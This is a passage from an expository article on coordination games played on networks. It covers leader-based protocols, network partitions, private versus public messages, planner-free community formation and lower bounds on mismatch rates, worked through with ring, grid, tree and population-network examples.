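| 5 | 0.081 | 21 | about 27 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 41 | about 77 |
| 20 | 0.028 | 81 | about 370 |
| 50 | 0.017 | 201 | about 24,000 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 401 | about 22 million |

Raising r from 1 to 10 lowers the bound by 0.26, but raising r from 10 to 100 lowers it by only 0.03 more. According to Newman and Watts, neighbourhoods much shorter than the typical gap between shortcuts grow in proportion to r, as on a plain ring, while much longer ones grow exponentially, as in a random network. At r = 10, about four segments in five already contain an agent with a shortcut. At r = 50, more than 99% of the agents a message reaches are elsewhere on the ring, in many separate stretches.

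This extra reach makes it possible to put the stretches at both ends of a shortcut into the same community, which keeps the shortcut intact. But small communities have almost no loops that pass through shortcuts, so a community made of m stretches keeps at most m − 1 shortcuts intact. Separating those stretches from the rest of the ring cuts about three ring ties per stretch (two if the stretch is a single agent). The division therefore always cuts more ties than there are shortcuts, and the inefficiency stays above s. For s = 0.01, the bound by Peretz and Kraizberg then rules out an inefficiency below about 0.0008 under any protocol.

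Extra reach helps again once a message can cross the whole network, because a single leader can then serve everyone and the inefficiency is 0. On a ring of a million agents, crossing the network takes on the order of 100 steps with these shortcuts and 250,000 without them.

The ring with shortcuts is one of the many small-world models that Hutchcroft and colleagues call non-amenable, but its inefficiency can still be small. With s = 0.01, using a leader for each segment achieves an inefficiency below 0.02 at r = 50, and most of the remaining mismatches are on the shortcuts. More generally, if a network can be divided by cutting a share c of its ties, adding long-range ties until they make up a share s of the total raises the share cut to at most s + (1 − s)c, because one can cut all the new ties too. A few long-range ties therefore do little harm to coordination, even if they greatly shorten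 distances.

### Reading data on real networks

*The anatomy of a population-scale social network* (Bokányi, Heemskerk and Takes, 2022) uses government registers to map 827 million ties among the 17.2 million people in the Netherlands. The ties link relatives, household members, next-door neighbours, schoolmates and colleagues. Average clustering is 0.40, yet the average distance between two people is only 4.64 steps. With parent–child ties alone, it is about 75 steps. Adding the other family and household ties reduces it to 9.7, adding next-door neighbours reduces it to 6.1, and adding schools and workplaces reduces it to 4.64.

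The clustering figure partly reflects how the network was built. The registers do not record who knows whom at work, so the network links all colleagues at firms with fewer than 100 employees, and each employee of a larger firm to the 100 colleagues who live closest. *MARS* (2026) points out that methods like this produce high clustering within each type of tie, whatever the underlying social system looks like. In the Dutch network, people with more ties tend to have higher clustering. On Facebook, clustering is lower among people with more friends, at 0.40 for those with five and about 0.14 for those with 100.

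Long-range ties are also hard to identify in such data. On the ring, almost every shortcut joins two agents with no neighbour in common, so counting such ties gives a good estimate of s. In the Dutch network, fewer than one tie in 2,000 is of this kind. The network might split very well if these were its only long-range ties, but Bokányi and colleagues find that the short distances come mostly from school classes, workplaces and neighbourhoods, which link many families at once. Ties within a school class usually belong to many triangles, even when the pupils' families are far apart in the network.

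A simple model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose every agent belongs to one family of ten and one workplace of ten, all members of a group are neighbours, and agents are assigned to workplaces at random. Every tie then belongs to a triangle, and clustering is 0.47. Keeping families together cuts every workplace tie, or half of all ties. Other divisions into small communities can cut only slightly fewer. Because the groups form almost no short loops, a community of m agents has members from more than m groups. There is only one group for every five agents, so the average group is split into more than five pieces. Leaving some groups whole and splitting the rest into single agents would cut the fewest ties, but that is still at least 44% of them.

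Real workplaces do not recruit at random, and the more the groups in people's lives overlap, the easier it should be to split the network. Excess closure, a measure that Bokányi and colleagues introduced, captures some of this overlap by counting only triangles that involve more than one type of tie, such as those that arise when a next-door neighbour is also a schoolmate. *Fragmentation of a longitudinal population-scale social network* (Bokányi, Kazmina and colleagues, 2026) followed the Dutch network from 2010 to 2021. The average number of ties per person hardly changed, and clustering fell by about 7%, but excess closure fell by 15.5%. Fewer ties belonged to several types at once, and people's contacts lived farther away. This suggests that the network became harder to split, although none of these measures counts the ties between communities.

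Leskovec, Lang and colleagues (2008), in *Community Structure in Large Networks*, examined more than 100 large social and information networks, some with tens of millions of members. For each set size, they looked for the set of members with the fewest outside ties relative to inside ties. The best-separated sets had about 100 members, and often a single tie connected them to the rest of the network. Above that size, the best sets had more and more outside ties relative to inside ties, and gradually blended into an expander-like core. In a grid, by contrast, the ratio of outside to inside ties keeps falling as sets get larger.

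This pattern resembles the network of tight groups, where small communities bring a large gain and bigger ones add little. But Leskovec and colleagues measured the best set of each size, whereas coordination depends on a division of the whole network. Many of their best sets lie on the outskirts of the network, so a typical member may be in a much less separate community. Still, the networks had clearly more structure at every size than random networks in which each member keeps the same number of ties. Real networks may therefore split better than a random model suggests.

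A more direct approach is to divide the network into communities of radius r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and see whether the share of ties cut keeps falling. Each division gives an upper limit on the inefficiency that agents can achieve at that r. Only a few values of r matter in the Dutch network, because a message that travels six or seven steps probably reaches most of the population. Reaching everyone from one person would take at least 11 steps, since the two people farthest apart in the main part of the network are 22 steps apart.

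## Coordinating through community leaders

The comparisons so far assumed that everyone in a community copies one agent's coin flip. Agents will do this only if it is in their interest. Hutchcroft and colleagues show that an agent does best by following its own community's leader, as long as leaders send their messages privately. This holds even for an agent on a border with one neighbour in its own community and nine in others.

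### The protocol

The leader protocol starts from a division of the network into communities of radius at most r. For now, assume that everyone knows the division and who the leaders are. The steps are:

1. Before the game, pick in each community a member who is within r steps of all the other members. This agent is the leader.
2. Each leader flips a fair coin to choose −1 or +1 and sends the result privately to the members of its community. Nobody sends any other message.
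3. All members, including the leader, play the leader's result.
4. Agents ignore every other message. A member who gets no valid message from its leader flips a coin of its own.

Step 1 is always possible, by the definition of a community. The protocol is action-symmetric because it consists only of flipping fair coins and copying the results.

Theorem 1 of Hutchcroft and colleagues states that on an (ε, r)-amenable network, this protocol is an equilibrium with expected inefficiency at most ε.

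Only cut ties contribute to the inefficiency, and each contributes 2 × ½ = 1 on average, so the expected inefficiency equals the share of ties cut. On an (ε, r)-amenable network, some division cuts at most a share ε of the ties, so the expected inefficiency under that division is at most ε.

### Why nobody gains by deviating

Suppose a member who is not a leader has p neighbours inside its community and q outside. If it follows its leader, it matches all p inside neighbours and, on average, half of the outside ones. Each mismatch subtracts 2 from its payoff, so its expected payoff is −q. If it plays the opposite of what its leader sent, it mismatches with all p inside neighbours and still matches half of the outside ones on average, for an expected payoff of −2p − q. If it ignores the message and always plays +1, its expected payoff is −p − q. Following is at least as good as the alternatives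 for any p and q. With one neighbour inside and nine outside, the three expected payoffs are −9, −11 and −10.

A non-leader could also send messages, but everyone ignores them.

A leader has more options. It gains nothing by replacing the fair coin flip with any other rule, such as always sending +1, because its neighbours inside the community would match it either way and those outside would still match it half the time. Sending different actions to different members, or playing something other than what it sent, can only reduce its matches inside the community. Writing to neighbours in the next community doesn't help either, because they follow only their own leader.

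All of this depends on agents being unable to predict their outside neighbours' actions, so the protocol uses private messages. Suppose an agent has one neighbour in its own community and two in another, and can overhear the other community's leader. Half the time the two leaders' coins agree, and the agent matches everyone. When they disagree, the agent loses 4 if it follows its own leader and 2 if it follows the other. Switching would cut its average loss from 2 to 1, so it would switch, leaving its inside neighbour worse off. The agent can't tell when to switch if the other leader's message is private. With public messages, the communities have to be chosen so that no agent is in this position.

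The theorem concerns Nash equilibrium, which does not require agents to respond sensibly to messages or silences that should never occur. For example, a member whose leader sends it nothing is supposed to flip a coin, but it might do better by guessing what the leader told the others. Hutchcroft and colleagues do not impose the stronger requirement that agents respond sensibly in such cases, though they believe that suitable versions of their equilibria would satisfy it.

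### The best protocol is the best partition

The converse of Theorem 1 also holds. If a leader protocol has expected inefficiency ε, then a share ε of the ties run between communities, because only those ties contribute to the inefficiency. Removing these ties leaves communities of radius at most r, so the network is (ε, r)-amenable.

Finding the best leader protocol is therefore the same problem as finding the division of the network that cuts the fewest ties. Any method for dividing a network, such as ball growing, produces a leader protocol, and any lower bound on the number of ties cut limits how efficient such a protocol can be. For example, in a large random network where everyone has three neighbours, no leader protocol with a short message radius can bring the inefficiency below a third.

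Peretz and Kraizberg prove a version of the converse without assuming any leaders. They start from a protocol in which any two agents either always match or act independently, and they group together the agents who always match. A group's common action can depend only on random choices that every member can learn about, because a member who could not learn about one of those choices would sometimes fail to match the others. Since the action is random, at least one agent must be within reach of the whole group, and that agent can serve as its leader.

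In their version the leader need not belong to the group, which can reduce the number of ties cut. Suppose r = 1 and nine agents form a ring, all tied to a hub in the middle. The hub also has eleven neighbours in a group of 100 agents who all know one another. The ring can copy the hub's coin while the hub follows a leader in the large group, which cuts the nine ties between the ring and the hub. If leaders have to be members, the hub can join the ring, which cuts its eleven ties to the large group. Otherwise the ring has no common leader and breaks into three pieces, which brings the total to twelve cut ties.

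An outside leader knows both its own coin and that of the leader it follows, but in a division that cuts the fewest possible ties, it is never tempted to play its own. It would be tempted only if it had more neighbours in the group it leads than in the group it belongs to, and then moving it to the group it leads would cut fewer ties.

### A ring of 21 agents

On a ring of 21 agents numbered in order, with r = 3, agents 1 to 7 form one community, 8 to 14 another and 15 to 21 the third. The leaders are the middle agents, 4, 11 and 18, each three steps from both ends of its community. The only ties between communities are 7–8, 14–15 and 21–1.

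The three coins all agree with probability 1/4, and then no ties mismatch. Otherwise one community differs from the other two, and the two ties linking it to them mismatch. On average, 1.5 of the 21 ties mismatch, or 1/14 of them. Doubling this fraction gives an expected inefficiency of 1/7, or about 0.14. If all agents flipped their own coins, an average of 10.5 ties would mismatch.

If the leaders on this ring used public messages, nothing would change. Agent 7, for example, would like to know what agent 11 has told agent 8, but agent 11 is four steps away and out of range.

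The losses fall on the six agents at the borders, who expect a payoff of −1 each, while the other fifteen always match both neighbours. A planner could spread the losses evenly by rotating the division by a random number of places and announcing the result before the game. Each tie would then be a border with probability 1/7, and every agent would expect a payoff of −2/7 before the draw.

Random partitions can also spread the cuts on other networks. The general bound on a tie's chance of being cut includes a factor of log n. *Stronger Directed Low-Diameter Decompositions with Sub-Logarithmic Diameter and Separation* (2025) explains that some networks require this factor.

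### Nothing does better on a long ring

Using messages to follow the local majority can do worse than following leaders. Under one such rule, each agent flips a coin, sends the result to everyone within three steps, and plays the majority among the seven coins it knows. Two neighbours have six of these coins in common, so they mismatch only if the six split three against three, which has probability 20/64, and the two remaining coins differ, which has probability 1/2. The inefficiency is 0.31, more than twice the 1/7 that leaders achieve. With r = 10, the majority rule gives 0.18 and leaders give 0.05.

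Hutchcroft and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do better than leaders on a ring whose length is a multiple of 2r + 1 and at least 5r. They measure the distance between two random actions X and Y as

d(X, Y) = E|X − Y|,

the average size of the difference. The average distance over all ties is the expected inefficiency I. Two independent fair coin flips are at distance 1.

Agents i and i + 2r + 1 are more than 2r steps apart, so their actions are independent and at distance 1. The distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going through intermediate agents can never make the total shorter. Hence

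1 = d(a_i, a_{i+2r+1}) ≤ d(a_i, a_{i+1}) + d(a_{i+1}, a_{i+2}) + … + d(a_{i+2r}, a_{i+2r+1}).

The right-hand side has one term for each of the 2r + 1 ties between the two agents. A ring of n agents has n such stretches, one starting at each agent, and each tie belongs to 2r + 1 of them. Adding up the n inequalities gives

n ≤ (2r + 1) · n · I,

so I is at least 1/(2r + 1), which is exactly what leaders achieve.

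In the ring of 21, agents seven steps apart choose different actions half the time. Whenever they do, at least one of the seven ties between them is a mismatch, so each stretch of seven ties has at least 0.5 mismatches on average. The ring consists of three such stretches, so it has at least 1.5 mismatches on average.

The inequality holds on any ring with at least 4r + 2 agents, but leaders achieve equality only if the communities fit without a remainder. A ring of 22 agents with r = 3 needs four communities, which gives an inefficiency of 4/22, or 0.18, against a lower bound of 0.14. The remainder adds less than 1/n to the inefficiency, so it has little effect on long rings. With 1,000 agents, leaders achieve 0.1430 and the bound is 0.1429.

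Because the proof does not assume that agents want to follow the protocol, it shows that even perfectly obedient agents could do no better. Requiring an equilibrium therefore does not reduce what agents can achieve on these rings.

The limit depends on there being only two actions. Peretz and Kraizberg consider agents on a ring who can choose any real number. Each agent takes a weighted sum of the coins within r steps, giving its own coin the most weight and more distant coins less. For r = 3, the weights are proportional to 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the sums are scaled to have variance 1, one minus the covariance of two neighbours' numbers is 1/11, compared with 1/7 for leaders. For r = 10, it is 1/81, compared with 1/21 for leaders.

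Real numbers do better because this measure equals half the average squared difference, and with squaring, several small steps add up to less than one large jump. For a move from −1 to +1, half the squared difference is ½ × 2² = 2 in a single jump, but totals only 7 × ½ × (2/7)² = 2/7 over seven equal steps. Neighbours who choose room temperatures can change them gradually across a region, but neighbours who choose names for a new object can't do the same, because there is no halfway point between two names.

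On most networks, the argument for the ring is too weak to show whether leaders are optimal. Applying it along the rows and columns of a large grid gives the same lower bound of 1/(2r + 1), about half of what square communities achieve. Peretz and Kraizberg prove that leaders are not optimal on some networks.

### Recommendations instead of messages

The ring proof uses only the facts that each action is equally likely to be −1 or +1 and that distant actions are independent. It therefore also covers a broader kind of equilibrium that doesn't explicitly involve messages.

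Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that all players know, and tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. Hutchcroft and colleagues call a correlated equilibrium local if its distribution is r-local, meaning that the actions of any two groups of agents more than 2r steps apart are independent. In the coordination game, an agent told to play +1 obeys if it expects at least as many of its neighbours to play +1 as −1.

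Hutchcroft and colleagues see this concept as close in spirit to local messages and find it appealing, partly because it does not require specifying in detail who can write to whom and who can read what. It also includes every equilibrium of the game with messages. In such an equilibrium, agents more than 2r steps apart already act independently. No agent can gain by switching to the opposite action every time its strategy prescribes +1, so it would also obey a mediator who told it to play +1.

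It is unclear whether local correlated equilibria allow better coordination than messages, because messages cannot necessarily produce every r-local distribution. The clearest examples come from a different problem, in which neighbours have to differ. *Finitely dependent coloring* (Holroyd and Liggett, 2014) constructs a random colouring of an infinite line with three colours, in which neighbours always have different colours and the probabilities are the same everywhere along the line. The colours of groups more than two steps apart are independent, so the distribution is r-local with r = 1. Yet if all agents apply the same rule to independent random numbers within a fixed distance, they cannot ensure that neighbours always have different colours, however large the distance and however many colours they use.

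The construction assigns random colours to agents in a row, one at a time and in random order. If two agents ever have the same colour with no coloured agent between them, the whole row starts again. The final colouring has the required independence, although the reason is far from obvious. With four colours, even groups two steps apart are independent. The method does not produce independence at any fixed distance with two colours, or with five or more.

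Computer scientists use the same kind of independence to define a model of computation called the bounded-dependence model. *On the Limits of Distributed Quantum Computing* (2025) describes this model, in which an outcome has locality T if parts of the network more than 2T steps apart are independent. At a fixed T, some tasks that require identical processors to behave differently are possible in this model but not in the LOCAL model, where processors communicate step by step.

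These examples do not show that a mediator could help neighbours match. In the coordination game, agents can have different roles, such as leader and member, whereas in the colouring problem they all use the same rule. If agents on a line had different roles, they could alternate between two colours. Researchers also know few ways to build distributions of this kind, so it is hard to say what a mediator could achieve. According to *Finitely Dependent Processes on Subshifts* (Chandgotia and Thorat, 2026), one of the main methods other than applying a local rule to independent random numbers still relies on Holroyd and Liggett's colourings.

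For the game with messages, Theorem 2 of Hutchcroft and colleagues shows that low inefficiency is possible only on networks that split into small communities. The proof traces each agent's action back to the independent random choices of agents within r steps, but a general r-local distribution may not arise from such choices. Hutchcroft and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for local correlated equilibria.

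## Public messages and communities that nobody assigns

The leader protocol assumes that leaders can message their members privately and that everyone already knows which community they belong to. Hutchcroft and colleagues drop these assumptions one at a time. In both cases, agents on a network that splits well into communities can still match most of their neighbours, but the guarantees are weaker. When no planner assigns the communities, messages also have to travel further.

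### When outsiders can read the leader's message

Suppose each agent can send only one message, which everyone within r steps reads. The protocol can then fail at an agent who has more neighbours in other communities than in its own and can read the messages of those communities' leaders.

The binary tree with 12 levels and r = 3 has 136 such agents. Its 273 communities are trees of four levels, each led by the agent at the top. Unless its community is at the bottom of the whole tree, an agent in a community's bottom row has its parent inside the community and its two children outside. Each child leads its own community, so the agent can read both of their coins. A quarter of the time, the children's coins agree with each other and differ from the coin of the agent's leader, and the agent will then side with its children.

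To prevent this, Hutchcroft and colleagues use stable communities, in which every member has at least as many neighbours inside as outside (½-cohesive groups, in the economist Stephen Morris's terminology). Even if a member knows that all its outside neighbours will play the opposite of what its leader sent, it cannot gain by joining them.

Segments of a ring and squares on a grid are already stable. An agent at the end of a segment has one neighbour inside and one outside, and an agent in the corner of a square has two of each. With public messages, the inefficiency therefore stays at 1/(2r + 1) on the ring and 1/(r + 1) on the grid.

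Some communities work with public messages even though they are not stable. For example, each of the four tips of a diamond on a grid has one neighbour inside the diamond and three outside. But if every diamond consists of exactly the agents within r steps of its leader, no agent can read the messages of another diamond's leader, so none is tempted to follow them.

### Expelling members until a community is stable

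If a community is not stable, a planner can repair it before the game:

1. Find a member with more neighbours outside the community than inside.
2. Expel it.
3. Repeat until no such member is left.

Expelling a member with p neighbours inside the community and q outside, where q is greater than p, removes q ties from the boundary and adds p. The boundary therefore shrinks by q − p ties, which is at least one, so a community with 20 boundary ties can lose at most 20 members before the procedure stops.

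In the binary tree, the repair dissolves some communities. A community in the middle of the tree has 15 members and 17 boundary ties, one leading up and 16 leading down. Each of the eight agents in its bottom row has one neighbour inside and two outside, and expelling all eight reduces the boundary to 9 ties. The four agents in the next row then also have one neighbour inside and two outside. Expelling them leaves 5 boundary ties, and expelling the two above them leaves 3. The last agent has no neighbours left inside and is expelled too. The 256 communities at the bottom of the tree are stable, but the other 17 dissolve, leaving all 255 agents in the top eight levels without a community.

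Hutchcroft and colleagues prove (Theorem 4) that on an (ε, r)-amenable network where nobody has more than d neighbours, public messages allow an equilibrium with expected inefficiency at most εd.

One way to prove this is to add up the agents' losses. Let T be the number of ties in the network, and let b be the number of boundary ties, summed over all the original communities. Each cut tie belongs to two boundaries, so b is at most 2εT. If the repair expels u agents, the remaining communities have at most b − u boundary ties between them. Their members always match one another, so they can lose only on those ties, and at most 2 on each. An expelled agent could always flip a coin, which would cost it 1 per neighbour on average, so in equilibrium it loses at most d. The total expected loss is therefore at most

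2(b − u) + du ≤ db,

as long as d is at least 2. A mismatched tie costs each of its two ends 2, so the inefficiency equals the total loss divided by 2T. This is at most db/2T, and hence at most εd.

The proof sums losses by agent because an individual tie to an expelled agent may mismatch more than half the time. For example, a group of expelled agents who are mostly one another's neighbours could all play the opposite of what a nearby leader sends.

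### What the expelled agents do

Members of stable communities copy their leader, but the protocol has no such simple rule for expelled agents. They can read every leader within r steps, and their best action depends on what other expelled agents do. For example, two expelled neighbours who read the same two leaders could both copy the first or both copy the second.

Hutchcroft and colleagues treat the choice as a smaller game among the expelled agents. Each agent picks a rule that assigns an action to every combination of leaders' messages it might read. There are finitely many such rules, and swapping −1 and +1 everywhere leaves all payoffs unchanged. John Nash proved in 1951 that a finite game with a symmetry has an equilibrium, possibly a randomized one, with the same symmetry. The smaller game therefore has an equilibrium in which all the expelled agents use action-symmetric strategies.

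Leaders' incentives also depend on this symmetry. If an expelled neighbour were more likely to copy a +1 than a −1, a leader next to it would prefer to send +1, and the leader's coin would no longer be fair. With action-symmetric strategies, the neighbour is equally likely to match the leader whichever action the leader sends. A leader also gains nothing by sending some other message, because everyone who reads it would flip a coin. A leader that the repair expels from its own community keeps sending the coin's result to that community but chooses its own action like any other expelled agent.

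Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but does not determine which one the agents will play. When there are several, the expelled agents face a small version of the original problem. A planner who already assigns the communities can also choose the equilibrium. To find one, the planner starts with any action-symmetric rules and lets one expelled agent at a time switch to a better rule. A mismatch lowers the payoffs of both agents on a tie by the same amount, so each switch lowers the expected number of mismatches in the whole network. The number of rules is finite, so the switching must end, and it ends in an equilibrium.

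This method gives a much tighter bound for the binary tree than Theorem 4 does. Suppose each agent in the sixth to eighth levels copies the leader it reaches by always going down to the left. Agents in the top five levels flip coins, because no leader's message reaches them. Of the 4,094 ties, 286 then join agents whose actions are independent, which gives an inefficiency of 7.0%. Any switches from there only lower the inefficiency, so the tree has a public-message equilibrium with an inefficiency of at most 7.0%, compared with 6.6% for private messages. Theorem 4 guarantees only an inefficiency of at most three times 6.6%, or about 20%.

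### Borders drawn by chance

Even with private messages, somebody has to decide where one community ends and the next begins. On a ring, the first border could go between agents 7 and 8 or just as well between agents 8 and 9, but everyone needs to have the same border in mind.

Theorem 5 of Hutchcroft and colleagues removes the need for a planner on networks that look the same around every agent out to distance 2r + 1. Examples include rings and tori, which are square grids whose opposite edges are joined. All agents follow the same instructions, and nobody has a special role before the game starts.

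The protocol builds communities out of tiles, which are copies of one well-shaped community. On a torus with r = 20, a tile is a square of 21 by 21 agents. It can lie anywhere, so each agent belongs to 441 possible tiles, one for each position it can have in the square. The protocol has five steps:

1. Each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every tile it belongs to, plus one extra number, and broadcasts them all.
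2. For each tile, everyone adds up the members' numbers for that tile and keeps only the part after the decimal point. If the result is at most p, a small probability fixed in advance, the tile is selected.
3. All ties on the border of a selected tile count as cut. An agent who is in no selected tile forms a community of one.
4. The connected pieces that remain are the communities. In each, the member with the highest extra number is the leader.
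5. The leader flips a coin and sends the result privately to the members, who copy it.

Agents send all their messages at the same time, so in step 5 they don't yet know whether they will lead or whom. Each agent therefore flips a separate coin for every community it might lead, labels each result and sends it to the agents concerned. Only the actual leaders' coins count. The game allows this because it doesn't limit the length of messages, but the number of possible communities is enormous. If there were a second round of messages, each leader would need only one coin.

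Messages have to travel 4r steps, or 80 in this example. An agent in one corner of a selected tile may share a community with an agent in the opposite corner, 40 steps away. A second selected tile may cut off that other agent, and the second tile's far corner can be another 40 steps away. To know who is in its community, the first agent needs the numbers of everyone in the second tile.

Theorem 5 still relies on private messages for the coins, so it doesn't cover agents who lack both a planner and private messages. Overlapping tiles can leave thin strips between their borders. If a strip is one agent wide, an agent at its end has one neighbour inside the strip and three outside.

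### A draw that no single agent can steer

Agents prefer not to be on a border, so they have a reason to influence which tiles are selected. If one agent drew the number for a whole tile, it could announce whichever number suited it. Adding everyone's numbers prevents this.

Suppose a tile has two members, who send 0.37 and 0.85. The sum is 1.22, and dropping the whole part gives a result of 0.22. The first member cannot make any result more likely by always sending 0.9. The second member's number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and adding 0.9 and dropping the whole part only shifts it around a circle, so the result is also equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The same holds for any number the first member sends, and for tiles of any size, as long as at least one other member draws at random.

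Agents use a separate number for each tile, so the results for different tiles are also independent, even given everything a single agent sends. Hutchcroft and colleagues take this method from secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that Adi Shamir introduced in 1979. They encode the numbers so that swapping −1 and +1 does not change them, which keeps the protocol action-symmetric.

The extra number needs no such protection, because an agent gains nothing by sending the highest possible number to make itself leader. Leaders and followers both match everyone in their community and, on average, half of their other neighbours.

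The device requires agents to send their numbers simultaneously, because an agent who read the others' numbers first could produce any sum it liked. All the members of a tile could also do this by working together, but a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one agent at a time.

### The price of doing without a planner

The inefficiency again equals the share of ties that the protocol cuts. Let M be the number of possible tiles that contain a given agent. Hutchcroft and colleagues set p = ln(1/ε)/M, so each agent is in ln(1/ε) selected tiles on average. With r = 20, ε is 1/21 and the average is about 3.

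An agent is in no selected tile with probability (1 − p)^M, which is at most ε. Isolating these agents therefore raises the share of ties cut by at most ε.

The rest of the cuts are on the borders of selected tiles. On a network of n agents, the sizes of the selected tiles add up to n·ln(1/ε) on average. An (ε, r)-amenable network where everyone has d neighbours contains a tile with at most εd border ties per member. The selected tiles thus have at most εdn·ln(1/ε) border ties in total, while the network has dn/2 ties. The share of ties cut along borders is at most 2ε·ln(1/ε), and the whole share is at most

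ε(1 + 2 ln(1/ε)).

Hutchcroft and colleagues state the bound as ε(1 + ln(1/ε)), without the 2. Their proof counts border ties in one direction but counts all ties in the network in both directions. For r = 20, their formula gives 0.19 and the corrected one gives 0.34.

One can calculate the inefficiency exactly on the torus. Of the possible tiles, 420 contain both of two given neighbours and 42 contain only one of them. The tie between them survives if none of the 42 is selected (probability 0.75) and at least one of the 420 is (probability 0.95). The probability that it survives is therefore 0.71, and the inefficiency is 0.29. No value of p brings the inefficiency below 0.28.

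A planner with a message radius of 20 achieves a mismatch rate of 1/21, or about 0.05. But the agents in this protocol send messages over 80 steps, and a planner with a radius of 80 could use squares of 81 by 81 agents and achieve 1/81, or about 0.012. With the same reach, mismatches are therefore more than 20 times as common without a planner.

Much of this loss could be avoided by giving the overlap between two selected tiles to one of them. The protocol currently cuts along both borders, which makes the overlap a community of its own. Instead of selecting tiles, agents could rank them by their random sums, and each agent could join the tile with the lowest sum among those that contain it. Agents who join the same tile would form a community and choose a leader as before. Two neighbours would then join different communities only if, among the 462 tiles that contain at least one of them,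 the tile with the lowest sum is one of the 42 that contain only one of them. The probability of this is 42/462, or about 0.09.

The ranking is as hard to steer as the selection, and 80 steps are still enough. On any network that Theorem 5 covers, the same argument gives an inefficiency of at most 2ε. When ε is less than about 0.37, this is below the published bound of ε(1 + ln(1/ε)). The published bound is therefore correct for such ε, although the protocol in its proof does not achieve it.

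| Radius of tiles, r | Message radius, 4r | Inefficiency, selected tiles | Inefficiency, ranked tiles | Planner with message radius 4r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

### Networks that vary from place to place

No single tile shape fits a network in which agents have different surroundings. The random rule that Benjamini and colleagues use in their proof about local patterns works for such networks. It selects small sets of agents according to how often sets with the same surroundings are pieces of a good division, and cuts around them. Let k be the largest number of agents in a piece, and R the distance up to which the rule compares surroundings.

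If the good division cuts γ ties per agent and nobody has more than d neighbours, the random rule cuts at most 4γ·ln(3d/γ) ties per agent on average. For example, if everyone has three neighbours and the good division cuts one tie per 100 agents, or 0.7% of all ties, the random rule cuts at most 18% of ties on average. In the worst case, the distance R is about 10k·d^(2k+1)/γ, which in this example is more than 10^100 steps for pieces of 100 agents. Regular networks need a far smaller R.

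The rule also still depends partly on a planner. Agents no longer need to know their place in a particular division, but they need a common list of selection probabilities, and computing that list requires a good division of the whole network. Hutchcroft and colleagues consider the rule too complicated to be a plausible way for people to coordinate.

Agents can also form communities using a partition oracle, which finds the community of any given agent. They can draw the oracle's random strings themselves and broadcast them. Hassidim, Kelner and colleagues (2009) explain in *Local graph partitions for approximation and testing* how the agents could then run the oracle locally. Each agent collects the random strings within a fixed distance and simulates the oracle for a limited number of steps. If the simulation doesn't finish within that limit, the agent forms a community of its own, which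 adds only a few cuts if the limit is high enough.

This works on any family of networks that splits and has bounded degree, and the number of cuts has no logarithmic factor. But the communities may have to be very large. For a long ring, the general result of Hassidim and colleagues guarantees that at most 20% of the ties are cut, with communities of up to 54 million agents, whereas a planner could reach 20% with communities of five.

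### Random head starts

In *Parallel Graph Decompositions Using Random Shifts*, the computer scientists Miller, Peng and Xu (2013) give a much simpler rule that needs neither tiles nor a list of probabilities. Every agent tries to start a community. It draws a random head start from an exponential distribution with mean 1/β, and its claim spreads through the network at one step per unit of time. Each agent joins the community whose claim reaches it first.

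A tie can be cut only if the second claim reaches its midpoint less than one unit of time after the first. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so if a head start exceeds a given length, the excess follows the same distribution. The first claim's lead is therefore less than one unit with probability at most 1 − e^(−β), which is slightly below β. With β = 0.1, the rule cuts fewer than 10% of the ties on average, on any network.

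The drawback is that a claim may have to travel far. An agent never joins another whose head start is shorter than the distance between them, so the longest head start limits the radius of the communities. With n agents, the longest head start is on average about (ln n + 0.58)/β, or 144 steps for a million agents and β = 0.1. Distributed versions of the rule have a similar drawback. The one in *Fast Distributed Approximation for Max-Cut* (2017) takes a number of rounds of order (log n)/β. Another, reviewed in *The Complexity of Distributed Approximation of Packing and Covering Integer Linear Programs* (2023), removes agents rather than ties and takes 4 ln(n)/λ rounds to remove a share of order λ, or about 550 rounds for a million agents and λ = 0.1.

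These algorithms assume that processors follow instructions, but in the coordination game, an agent who could choose its own head start would choose a long one to be in the middle of a large community, away from the borders. The random sums could also prevent this if each agent's head start depended on numbers from several agents.

On a grid, the rule works with a message radius that does not depend on the size of the network. Only 4k agents are at distance k, and each has a head start longer than k with probability e^(−βk). This probability falls much faster than 4k grows. With β = 0.1, the probability that an agent joins someone more than 150 steps away is below 0.2% on a grid of any size.

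In a large random network where everyone has three neighbours, the number of agents at a given distance roughly doubles with each step. With β = 0.1, the chance that an agent has a long enough head start falls by only about 10% per step. The expected number of such agents therefore keeps rising with distance until the network runs out of agents, and claims from far away usually win. Keeping claims local requires β above ln 2 (about 0.69), and at that point the rule may cut half of all ties.

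## Why no protocol succeeds on a network that does not split

On a network that does not split, agents might still hope to match well by using messages in some cleverer way than copying a leader. Theorem 2 of Hutchcroft and colleagues rules this out. If any action-symmetric protocol with message radius r has expected inefficiency ε, then the network is (√(8ε), r)-amenable. The protocol need not be an equilibrium, so even agents who obey every instruction are subject to the theorem. (The statement needs a small qualification about who may be a leader, which comes up in the last step of the proof.)

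For example, a protocol with an inefficiency of 0.001 can exist only if some division into communities cuts at most √0.008, or 8.9%, of the ties. In the other direction, the theorem limits all protocols at once. If the best leader protocol has inefficiency δ, then δ is also the smallest share of ties that any division cuts, so δ ≤ √(8ε) for every protocol. Hence

ε ≥ δ²/8.

In a large random network where everyone has three neighbours, δ is above 1/3, so no protocol with a short message radius gets below 1/72, or about 0.014. When everyone has ten neighbours, δ is above 0.8 and no such protocol gets below 0.08.

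The limit is often far too low because of the square. It never exceeds 1/8, and on a long ring with r = 3 it is only 0.0026, even though no protocol there has inefficiency below 1/7. The theorem is more useful for deciding whether inefficiency can approach zero, which it cannot do in a family of networks that does not split.

The proof starts from an arbitrary protocol and measures how much each agent's action depends on each nearby agent. It then uses these measurements to assign leaders so that neighbours who usually match also usually get the same leader.

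### Breaking an action into pieces

Let Z_j be all the random choices that agent j makes, including those it uses to generate messages. The Z_j are independent. Under any protocol, agent i's action is a function of the Z_j of agents within r steps of i. By action symmetry, the action is equally likely to be −1 or +1, so it has mean 0 and variance 1.

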